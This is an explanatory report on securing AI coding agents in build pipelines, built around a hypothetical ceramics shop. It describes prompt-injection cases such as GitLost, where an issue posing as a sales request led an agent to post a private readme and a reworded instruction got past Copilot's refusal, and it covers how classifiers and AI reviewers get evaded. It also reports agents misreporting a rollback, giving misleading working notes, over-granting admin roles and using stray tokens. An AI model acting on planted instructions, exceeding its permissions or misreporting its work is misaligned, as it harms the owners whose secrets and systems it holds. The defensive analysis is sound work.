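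According to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026), the confusion arose because Snowflake had "squashed" the pull request, combining all its commits into one and keeping all the co-authors. The label on the combined commit showed that Autofix had contributed, but not which changes it had made.

Wiz corrected its article within hours. Its technology chief, Ami Luttwak, accepts in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that Copilot did not create the lines and says that looking at a pull request's co-authors "is not enough". GitHub says a person wrote them. The engineer's name on the commit would not prove this by itself, because people also commit AI assistants' suggestions under their own names. Wiz's article still says it is unclear whether the change was AI-assisted.

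The flaw got past more than one check. The engineer's commit was merged almost ten months later, and whoever merged it evidently did not notice the problem. According to Wiz, GitHub's Advanced Security scanner analyzed the final version, including the vulnerable file, and raised no alert. GitHub had published a warning about this pattern a month before the engineer's commit.

GitHub says Copilot Autofix never reviewed the vulnerable code. GitHub's statement and Wiz's account may both be true, although The Next Web considers them incompatible. Autofix proposes fixes for problems the scanner reports, so it would have had no reason to look at that file if the scanner found nothing there. Only GitHub has the logs that would show what happened.

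Audit logs were more useful for identifying who had used the flaw. Wiz says they showed no outside access except its own during the five days, and that every unusual query came from its testing addresses. Snowflake also reports no evidence of unauthorized access. The logs are not public, so outsiders cannot check either company's account. The investigation was also easier than it would be after a real attack, because Wiz had come forward and could identify its own addresses.

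### Gaps in the records

The Snowflake dispute concerned a single commit in a public repository. Reconstructing what an agent did on a live system can be harder, because the agent often acts under someone else's name. Amazon gave its AI tools the permissions of the engineer using them. If the shop's two developers and their agents all use one hosting key, the hosting company's log shows the same key for everything they do. If an agent had its own identity, its actions could be told apart from the developers' actions, though the log would still not show who had given it the task.

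Logs are also scattered among companies. Suppose the gift-card agent has the hosting key and deletes part of the live site at 12:20. The agent's vendor has the session log, which shows the command. GitHub has the pull request and the workflow logs. The hosting company has a record of the deletion and of which key authorized it. Unless these systems share an identifier for the task, the developers have to match the entries by time, which may fail if two agents were using the key at once.

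The company that runs the model may not be able to supervise an unattended agent in the customer's place. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to connect separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. It can see individual actions, but it cannot always tell how they fit together or whether a person later reviewed the result in a system it cannot observe.

The agent's own explanation is the easiest record to read and the least reliable. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Mythos 5's working notes at first misled Anthropic about why it had attacked real systems. Investigators can use a summary of an agent's reasoning, or its pull request description, to decide where to look. To establish what happened, they need logs that the agent could not write or alter, such as the hosting company's.

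### AI as the reviewer

If people tire of checking an agent's work and are often away, another model could check it instead. A model can check the agent's actions before they run or its code before a merge, and there is better evidence for checking actions.

Claude Code's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. In one example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but the classifier blocked it. A reviewer reading a pull request hours later could not have stopped the assignment, so this kind of check suits background agents well.

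The classifier still misses some attacks. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The lower rate in auto mode supports the classifier, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

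An AI reviewer can read every line of a long pull request at any hour and will catch some errors that a tired colleague would miss. But attackers can manipulate its review through files in the same repository, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may miss the same errors. A check can also run on the right file and still miss a well-known kind of flaw, as Snowflake's scanner did.

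Passing tests do not guarantee that an agent has fixed a vulnerability. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to repair six complex vulnerabilities. Few of the repairs closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some added fragile code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers work for the password-manager company 1Password, and six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine fixes. But a reviewing model that relies mainly on test results could approve a patch that leaves the underlying cause in place.

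Agarwal and colleagues, after analyzing 3,100 articles and online discussions by developers, argue that whether AI improves or weakens review depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organizes the work. The figures on approvals suggest that it is sensible to let models check the many routine steps and to ask people about a few important changes. At the shop, an AI reviewer could read the whole gift-card pull request, while a developer concentrates on the checkout code, the workflow files and any test that will run with the payment key.

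## GitHub Agentic Workflows, an agent without write access

GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source system for running coding agents in GitHub Actions, limits what an agent can do before anyone reviews its work. It gives the agent no keys or write access. The agent reads the repository and files a request for each change. A separate job carries out the requests that pass a series of checks.

*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released the tool for general use on October 28, after previews in February and June. It is available for every repository on github.com, on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans. The part that handles the agent's requests may still change, because its specification, GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), is a working draft dated October 1.

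### From a text file to a workflow

The ceramics shop could use the system to investigate failed builds, a use that GitHub (2026) suggested when it opened the public preview. One of the developers writes a Markdown file. The settings at the top specify which events start the agent, what it can read, which sites it can contact and which changes it can request. Below the settings, the developer instructs the agent in plain English to find out why the build failed and propose a fix. GitHub's compiler generates an ordinary workflow file from the Markdown file, and the developer pushes both to main.

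The compiler enforces some rules before anything runs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler's strict mode rejects a workflow that gives the agent write permission or uses a wildcard to allow sites. The compiler also pins each action to an exact commit, which protects the shop if an attacker takes over an action. The shop still has to trust the compiler and everyone who can change the main branch, because an edit to the settings can loosen the restrictions in all the later stages.

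### What the agent can read

One night the shop's build fails after an update to its date-picker package. A first job checks whether the account that triggered the event is allowed to start the agent. This stops strangers from running the agent, but not an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account.

A second job cleans any text that came with the event, such as the title and body of an issue. It removes links to sites outside the permitted list, shortens very long text and changes @mentions so that they notify nobody. It also replaces the angle brackets around HTML tags and hidden comments with parentheses. The words inside a hidden comment remain, so an instruction there would still reach the model. For Copilot cloud agent, by contrast, GitHub removes hidden text. The cleaning blocks tricks that rely on markup but can't filter out harmful requests written in plain English.

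GitHub also applies an "integrity filter" to the issues, comments and other GitHub content that the agent requests during its work. The filter drops anything whose author falls below a chosen level of trust. In public repositories, the default admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. This blocks the usual route for prompt injection, but a trusted author can still post unsafe text, for example by pasting in a customer's error message. In the shop's case, the author of the date picker can put text in the build log by having the package print it. The filter probably would not stop that, because it filters content by who posted it on GitHub.

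### Where the credentials are

The agent starts with a token that can read the repository but not change it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that in an ordinary workflow, every program on the runner can see the same environment variables and settings files. RyotaK, Guan and Meged reached credentials through this shared access.

Agentic Workflows runs the agent in its own container, an isolated part of the machine, and keeps the credentials in other containers. One of these is a proxy that holds the key to the model, adds it to the agent's requests, and forwards them to the model's vendor. Another is a gateway that holds the credentials for outside tools and starts each tool's server in its own container.

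A hijacked agent therefore cannot read the model key, but it can still use the key through the proxy. GitHub warns that the proxy does not protect against other code running in the agent's container, so a malicious package could presumably send its own requests at the shop's expense. By default, GitHub caps model use at about $10 per run.

A firewall allows web traffic only to listed sites and logs the requests. The shop has to add npm to the list so that the agent can install packages to test its fix. As with Copilot's firewall, an attacker may be able to send data out through a permitted site. GitHub also says the system is not meant to stop covert channels, which seem to include Meged's trick of spelling out a secret through download counts. An attacker who found such a channel would get no keys from the agent's container, but could still learn something about the shop's private code.

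All of this depends on the firewall, the gateway, the container software and the runner's operating system working as intended. Coding agents need the compilers and other programs on the runner, so GitHub compromises by giving the agent mostly read-only access to much of the runner's disk. But in the mode GitHub documents for this purpose, the agent can write to the runner's home and temporary folders.

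Worty and Madder escaped from Codex's sandbox through a shared temporary folder, so shared folders deserve attention. GitHub hides some paths from the agent, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* says owners can add their own steps before the agent starts. Such a step could leave a token in the home folder, as a careless setup script can with Codex.

### From a request to a pull request

By 3 a.m. the agent has a fix, which adds a small helper package that the date picker seems to need. It cannot push the change, so it calls a tool that records a request for a pull request and a patch containing the changed lines.

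GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs". They come in set types, such as opening an issue, adding a comment or proposing a pull request, and the agent can use only the types that the owner has listed. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives a default limit of one per run for opening, updating or closing an issue, so an agent that goes wrong can't open hundreds of issues in a single run under that limit.

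Fixed rules check the requests first, dropping any type of change that the shop did not allow, enforcing the limits, and removing unwanted links and known secrets. Planted text cannot change how these rules apply. But according to GitHub's documentation, the check for secrets searches for their exact values, so it would miss a secret that the agent had altered, as in Guan's attack on Copilot and Microsoft's on Claude. Keeping secrets out of the agent's container is therefore the more important protection.

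The owner can also restrict which files a pull request changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes lists of allowed, protected and excluded files. GitHub strips excluded files from the patch, and it can turn a change to a protected file into an issue for someone to review. The shop has good reason to protect its workflow files and checkout tests, because both affect what runs alongside the payment key.

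Next, a second AI agent reads the request, the patch and the original prompt. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and changes outside the task. If it finds any, the run ends without changing the repository. The job that runs this agent has no write permission either, so an attacker who hijacked it could at most get a bad request approved. But the check has the usual weaknesses of an AI reviewer, and by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent that did the work. Owners can add conventional security scanners to this job, and planted text could not manipulate those in the same way.

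The agent's cache may bypass these checks. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent job saves its cache before the second agent gives a verdict. If a hijacked agent could alter the cached files, they might influence a later run even if GitHub blocked the request.

A job with write permission starts only after the checks. Its permissions fit the type of request, so a job that adds a comment can write to issues but not to code. For the shop, the job pushes a branch and opens a draft pull request. According to Rojas, an owner can also require a person's approval before any such job runs. The separation stops a hijacked agent from pushing to main or editing a colleague's issue, both of which an attacker could do with the token RyotaK obtained. The owner has to trust the job with write permission to do only what the request describes.

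GitHub also lets the owner replace this job's GITHUB_TOKEN with another token, and the shop's tests could then start without a developer's approval.

### A harmful request that follows the rules

Suppose an attacker controls the date picker and planted the error message that led to this fix. According to the message, the new version needs the helper package, which the attacker wrote to steal keys. The agent installs the helper in its container, which holds no keys, and the build passes.

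The agent then requests one draft pull request adding one line to the list of packages. The shop has to permit such changes if it wants an agent to repair builds, since many repairs need them. The request contains no secret and touches no protected file. The second agent might flag the unfamiliar package, or it might accept the change because the change does what the task required.

The attacker still has no access to the shop's keys or its live site. But if a developer approves the test run in the morning, the helper's installation script can run on the machine that has the payment key. If the developer merges the change, the same script can run during deployment.

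### The GitLost attack

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes a similar use of a permitted comment, in which the security company Noma Security got an agentic workflow to publish the contents of a private repository. The workflow started when a person or another automation assigned an issue. It could reply with a comment and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the readme file from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. The attack did not need to break the separation between reading and writing, because the owner had allowed comments. The search for leaked credentials can also miss a private readme, which may not contain any.

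Copilot refused the planted instruction when it stood alone, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). It complied when the researchers reworded the instruction slightly so that it seemed to continue the existing task.

Noma calls the flaw critical, while Expert Insights describes a workflow with too many permissions and a model that the researchers could manipulate. The second description seems fairer, because the agent cannot read other repositories unless an owner supplies a personal access token that covers them. Noma also tested the attack only on its own repositories. But other organizations may well give the agent this kind of access. In its June announcement, GitHub quoted an executive at the car retailer Carvana who praised the system for "changes that span multiple repositories".

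Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not documented the flaw, and that Noma considered it impossible to fix in code. Noma is probably right that no code can make a model ignore every planted instruction. But the leak looks more preventable, because a fixed rule could stop a run from posting in a public repository after it has read a private one.

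GitHub had announced a similar plan in March, for policies based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of an item's author. The integrity filter now covers authors. Rojas reports that the October release also added enclaves meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories, but doesn't say whether GitLost prompted them. Owners can already limit which repositories the agent reads, as in GitHub's *Example* of a maintenance workflow.

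GitLost says little about how strong the containers are, because the researchers did not need to escape from one.

### What the separation costs

Setting up an agentic workflow takes more effort than adding a ready-made action, because the developer has to install GitHub's command-line tool, write and compile the file, and work out which sites and outputs each task needs. GitHub acknowledges that many coding agents expect full access to the machine and can break inside a container. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that organizations no longer have to store a personal access token to run Copilot. Claude, Codex and Gemini still need a stored key.

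The separation also makes the agent less effective at repairing builds. Because the writing job starts only after the agent has finished, the agent cannot push a fix, see whether it passes the shop's pipeline, and try again in the same run. It can run other tests in its container, but not the checkout tests, which need the payment key. The developer may receive a fix that has never passed those tests.

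Some tasks don't fit the standard outputs, such as rolling back a failed deployment or changing a setting at the hosting company. For these, owners can write custom jobs that act on the agent's output, or grant write permission directly. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the system's protections don't cover either option. If the shop's custom job pasted the agent's answer into a deployment command, it could recreate the prompt-to-script flaw that Wang and colleagues describe.

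A person makes the final decision on a standard pull request. ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported during the first preview that pull requests from these agents always need human approval and never merge automatically. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists a default of one draft pull request per run, but an agent that starts after every failed build could leave the shop's developers with several to read each morning. Yu and colleagues' findings suggest that the developers may read them less closely over time.

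The developers can check more than the pull request, because GitHub also saves the prompt, the patch, and logs of the agent's work and network requests. In the date picker example, the agent's log would probably show that it got the idea of adding the helper from the package's own error message. A developer who looked only at the one-line change would have no reason to be suspicious.

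## Recommended access restrictions

The ceramics shop's developers can close most of the six routes to production and still use an agent. Some restrictions need only a change in GitHub's settings, while others require more build time, a more expensive plan, or some of a colleague's attention every working day.

### Who publishes the advice and whether it is binding

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an agent that writes checkout code. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance, the longest of the government documents, with five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced it on April 30, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security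 Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on May 1.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote that document, published its own interim advice on August 20. It is working on formal guidance to replace the interim version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The interim advice is more flexible than the joint document. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organization first decides how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk is acceptable, then chooses controls to match.

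The six agencies' joint guidance refers readers to three general frameworks from NIST, the US standards institute, which did not co-write the guidance. The frameworks cover secure software development, AI risk, and "zero trust", which means checking every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. None is specific to coding agents.

Two companies give more practical advice. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, published in August 2026, recommends some controls for when an agent writes code and others for the pipeline that tests and releases it. Microsoft's threat researchers added a shorter checklist to their June report on the Claude Code flaw.

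| | ASD's ACSC and partners | NCSC advice, from Turner | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One per agent, listed in a registry | One per agent | A dedicated credential for each tool server | One key per environment and workflow |
| Human approval | High-impact or hard-to-reverse actions | Higher-risk uses | Most pull requests, and before production | No separate rule |
| Outgoing traffic | Approval where an error would be costly | Blocked unless listed | A private package registry | Counts toward the Rule of Two |
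| Stopping an agent | Tested incident response | Immediate halt, including network access | Not among its controls | Not on its checklist |

The sources all recommend giving an agent as little access as its task allows, and none relies on the model to refuse bad instructions. They differ most in how much they would let an agent do. AWS, which sells a coding agent, expects some low-risk changes to pass without human review as the tools mature.

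None of these documents is legally binding, so a company has to follow their recommendations only if a contract, regulator or internal policy requires it. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe their guidance as general material and accept no liability for its use. Other laws still apply. For example, a data protection law that covers the shop's customer records applies whether a person or an agent leaks them. In practice, the only limits the shop cannot decline are those GitHub builds into its software, such as the ban on Copilot merging its own work.

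OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. That position benefits OpenAI, which sells agents, but the six agencies also tell organizations to define legal accountability in their own policies.

### Merging into main

The shop can use GitHub's branch rules to require that every change to its main branch have a pull request and an approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. Both developers are administrators, so they should apply the rules to administrators too. They should also not let any bot merge agents' work automatically.

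AWS recommends this protection, along with security scans that block a merge into main if they find a critical problem. The same scans would only give warnings on other branches, because developers tend to find ways around checks that interrupt their work too often.

Requiring approval from another developer delays work when one of the shop's two developers is on holiday, because nobody can approve the other's changes. AWS also recommends a second reviewer for security-sensitive code, but the shop doesn't have one.

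### Code on branches and changes to workflow files

An agent's branch is dangerous mainly because the shop's test workflow holds the live payment key. Payment providers commonly issue test keys that cannot move real money, and the shop should use one in the workflow instead. Microsoft's advice to use a separate key for each environment and workflow supports this change. The tests will no longer cover the live payment service, so a developer should make one real purchase after each change to the checkout.

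The shop should move the hosting key and publishing token from the repository's general secrets to its production environment, and allow only jobs from the main branch to use that environment. It can do this on GitHub's Team plan. If an agent then edits a workflow on its own branch to request the hosting key, GitHub won't supply it.

GitHub also does not run workflows on Copilot's branches until a person approves them, and the shop should keep that setting. Agents from other vendors may not require this approval, so moving the secrets is more important for them.

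GitHub separates permission to change workflow files from permission to change code, so an owner can issue an agent a credential without the workflow permission. The developers would then have to repair broken workflows themselves. They can also require a particular person's approval before changes to the workflow folder enter main. The same requirement should cover CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and similar files, because once a malicious one is merged, every later agent will be given its instructions. AWS advises keeping such files under version control to prevent silent tampering, and reviewing an agent's tool settings as carefully as access policies.

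### Credentials on the agent's machine

The agent's machine should not hold any key that can change the live site or publish a package. This includes keys the owner did not deliberately provide, such as the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file. The NCSC also counts SSH keys, permissions granted to apps, and logged-in sessions. Willison advises keeping home directories away from unattended coding agents.

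If the gift-card agent needs the test server, the shop can issue a credential that works only there. ASD's ACSC recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. It also recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. The NCSC suggests using a proxy that adds the credential to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds it.

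Short-lived tokens and proxies both reduce the harm from a stolen credential, but neither prevents misuse while the agent is running. In the TanStack attack, the attackers used a short-lived token within minutes, and a hijacked agent can still send requests through a proxy. A key that never expires but can only restart the test server is safer than a one-hour key to the live database.

Access also tends to accumulate. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access and never reviews it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time because the actions appear in the logs as normal activity by a trusted agent.

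Keeping live keys away from the agent is somewhat less convenient for the shop, because the agent can no longer investigate faults on the live site directly. A developer has to reproduce the fault on the test server or copy the relevant logs into the task after removing customers' details.

### A separate identity for each agent

Each agent should have its own account and credentials. This makes the logs clearer and lets the developers revoke an agent's access without locking themselves out. ASD's ACSC also recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and having services refuse any agent not on it. For two developers, a short list of agents, owners and credentials is probably enough if they keep it up to date.

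The NCSC would also like outsiders to be able to recognize an agent's traffic, for example from identifying information in its requests. This would have helped the organizations that Claude and other models attacked during security tests, because they could have found out whom to contact.

### Shared caches and publishing accounts

AWS, Microsoft and the six agencies give general advice on isolating systems from each other, but they don't mention build caches, even though a cache probably connected Cline's triage agent to its publishing tokens. A team that follows only the guidance on agents could therefore leave this route open.

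These specific recommendations come from GitHub and from Khan, who reported the Cline flaw. The shop's deployment workflow should install its packages from scratch instead of restoring them from the cache. This adds perhaps a few minutes to each deployment. If the shop hosts its own runners, it should discard each one after a single job.

For the address-form package, the shop can authorize one workflow on npm, disallow ordinary publishing tokens, and have a developer approve each staged release. If it also publishes preview versions, it should release them as a separate package with separate credentials. People who test previews will then have to install a different package, which is slightly awkward.

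### An agent inside the pipeline

The shop's nightly agent, which reads bug reports in a scheduled workflow, needs only a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and the tools for reading reports. A second job that doesn't use a model can check the agent's answer against a list of permitted labels and apply those that match. AWS likewise recommends separating an agent that reads untrusted content from one that takes trusted actions, and Microsoft points readers to GitHub Agentic Workflows as an example to follow. This separation also prevents the agent from taking unexpected but useful actions, and someone has to maintain the second job.

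Microsoft also suggests using the system prompt to tell the agent that everything in an issue or file is untrusted data. The prompt should name the agent's one task and tell it to refuse anything else. Microsoft expects this to block only simple attacks. According to Turner, the NCSC adds that an agent may lose such instructions when its software condenses the earlier part of a long task, so developers may need to repeat the important ones.

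*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why nobody should rely on a prompt's wording for security. Programmers brought SQL injection under control by separating commands from data, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind. David C advises readers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it.

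### Limits on outgoing traffic

The NCSC advises blocking an agent's network access by default and allowing only a list of connections it needs. Where a list is too crude, a proxy can require a person to approve anything outside the agreed limits. The agency describes four levels of restriction, from an open network to a machine with no outside access that runs the model locally.

For the shop's agent, the list could contain GitHub and a private package registry. A private registry is safer than a public one here because the developers can let the agent download from it but not publish to it. However, the developers have to run the registry and approve each new package.

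The developers should also restrict internet access for the runner that tests the agent's branches, or make sure the runner holds nothing worth stealing.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

An organization should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, in the NCSC's words. This may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its process. The control has to work without the agent's help. In an August 2026 case discussed by Willison, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode let a malicious program start, then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

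For the shop, canceling the agent's session is not enough. A workflow that its branch started will continue on another machine, and an attacker may already have copied a key. The developers need a written procedure along these lines:

1. Cancel the session and every workflow run that came from the agent's branches.
2. Turn off its schedules and automations and suspend its account, so that nothing restarts it.
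3. Revoke every credential that the agent or those runs could reach. Then try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.
4. Copy the session, workflow and hosting logs to storage that the agent cannot change.
5. Clear the caches, and check main, recent releases and the live site before starting the agent again.

Cline's staff skipped the test of the old credential and deleted the wrong npm token, so a written list alone is not enough. The developers should also rehearse the procedure on a harmless task. The rehearsal will show them, before an incident, which parts of the business stop working without the hosting key.

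ASD's ACSC recommends testing incident response before an attack and giving agents no write access to logs. An earlier NCSC post also recommends deciding, before connecting an agent to real systems, who may intervene, as Greenberg reported. Because someone has to be available to intervene, the NCSC suggests running agents during office hours at first, and overnight only after the controls have worked. Microsoft suggests asking the provider of each key for alerts about unfamiliar network addresses or sudden increases in use, which might reveal a stolen key before anyone notices damage.

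### Where people should approve

Critics usually object that requiring so many approvals slows the work and that reviewers soon approve requests out of habit. There is good evidence for the habit, because Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests added up. AWS calls this "consent fatigue" and describes human review as a secondary control because reviewers miss things.

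Agents should ask for approval less often, and only where a mistake would be hard to undo. If the gift-card agent runs 60 commands and a developer spends 20 seconds on each request, the approvals take 20 minutes, spread over an hour in which the developer can do little else. Two five-minute approvals, one for the merge and one for the deployment, would take half as long and could wait until the developer is free.

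Asking people for approval less often probably also makes them pay more attention, since Claude Code users rejected plans for whole tasks far more often than individual requests, though not always for safety reasons. No study has yet tested whether people catch more dangerous changes when they approve deployments than when they approve many small requests.

At the shop, the steps that are hard to undo are running unreviewed code where live keys are available, deploying, publishing a package, and deleting data. The developers can take the live keys out of the test workflow, which is better than approving every run of unreviewed code. Delaying deletions by a day or two can partly replace approval. Restarting a test server needs no approval or delay.

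AWS recommends one approval after the security scans and another before production. The shop's GitHub Team plan does not provide the second approval, but a developer could start each deployment by hand instead. This works only if the agent's credential cannot start workflows. In a two-person firm, the second approval adds little unless the developer has new information to review, such as results from the test server.

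According to ASD's ACSC, the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that misidentifies a change as affecting only a test system, as happened at PocketOS, may not request approval.

The six agencies allow several agents to jointly approve moderate-risk actions, with a person added when the stakes are high. AWS is more cautious about agents checking each other and recommends using a different model for review. At the shop, an AI reviewer could reasonably screen every pull request, but its approval should not count toward the approvals required to merge.

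### The Rule of Two applied to three agents

Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to have any two of the three properties in the table, and its results differ greatly among three common kinds of agent.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or external communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue triager | Yes | Can be removed | Yes | Allowed without secrets or private data |
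| Internal bug fixer | Usually | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Deployment assistant | Can mostly be removed | Yes | Yes | Allowed, but dangerous |

Suppose the shop moves its address-form package to a public repository and has an agent label new issues. Strangers write the issues, and adding a label counts as a change, so under the rule the agent must have no sensitive access. That means no package-publishing tokens, private repositories or caches that a release workflow uses.

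Even for this agent, the owner has to decide what counts as sensitive. If the owner considers a token that can change issues but not code harmless, the agent passes the test but remains vulnerable to RyotaK's two-stage attack.

The bug fixer pushes branches to the shop's private repository, and its access to that code is arguably sensitive, so it would have to avoid untrusted input. But it downloads third-party packages and reads error reports that may contain customers' text. Meta would filter these inputs by author and have people review whatever the filter wrongly blocks, but two developers are unlikely to do that for hundreds of packages.

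The agent therefore has all three properties. Meta allows this under supervision, such as human approval. In Microsoft's version, a workflow should never have all three at once, even under supervision. A team following the "Rule of Two" could allow this agent with supervision or reject it entirely, depending on whose version it read.

Meta also lets an agent change its combination during a session. An agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems. This would prevent a planted instruction from making the agent send the shop's code to an attacker. But the instruction stays in the agent's context and can still influence the branch it pushes, so someone has to check the branch before its code runs anywhere that holds keys.

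David C passes on a simpler principle, from an online discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If this were applied strictly, the bug-fixing agent could not push a branch after reading a customer's error message, because the customer couldn't push one. A workable compromise would be to run the tests on the agent's branch with a read-only token and no secrets, as Khan wanted GitHub to do for Copilot.

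That principle also covers the combination of untrusted input and the power to make changes, which Willison had objected to in the Rule of Two. Willison notes that Meta has since relabeled its permitted combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

The deployment assistant holds the hosting key and changes the live site, so it must not receive untrusted input. The shop can mostly ensure this by giving the assistant only a version number, test results and measurements of the site's health. It would have to withhold raw server logs, because customers can put text in them.

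The assistant then passes the test, but it could still delete the live site by mistake, because the rule does not cover accidents like those at AWS and PocketOS. It also needs a role that lets it install or roll back a tested version but not delete anything, and a person should approve each deployment. Under the six agencies' advice, the shop should probably use an ordinary script instead.

### What to do first

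Researchers have measured the effects of only some of these restrictions. Isbarov and colleagues tested several on live workflows, but with only nine attacks and five ordinary tasks. The other recommendations rest on expert judgment and on what went wrong in particular incidents.

| Priority | Restriction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep live keys away from the agent and from workflows that run its branches | Judgment, supported by several incidents |
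| 2 | Don't leave the GITHUB_TOKEN on disk, and restrict the agent's tools | Measured: the first stopped three of nine attacks, the second stopped every credential theft |
| 3 | Accept work only from trusted authors | Measured: stopped all nine attacks, which came from outsiders |
| 4 | Protect main, and have a person approve deployments, releases and deletions | Judgment; experiments support asking less often |
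| 5 | Deploy without a shared cache, and separate publishing accounts | Judgment, supported by the Cline incident |
| 6 | Give each agent its own identity, and rehearse revoking it | Judgment, supported by Cline's failed revocation |
| 7 | Allow only listed outgoing connections | Judgment; researchers have found ways through permitted sites |

Removing the live keys comes first because it limits the damage from both hijacked agents and honest mistakes, although no experiment has measured its effect. The token change comes second because it is a one-line setting with no measured drawbacks.

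A public project that lets strangers start an agent should put the third item first. The shop can postpone that item until it opens the address-form repository to the public.
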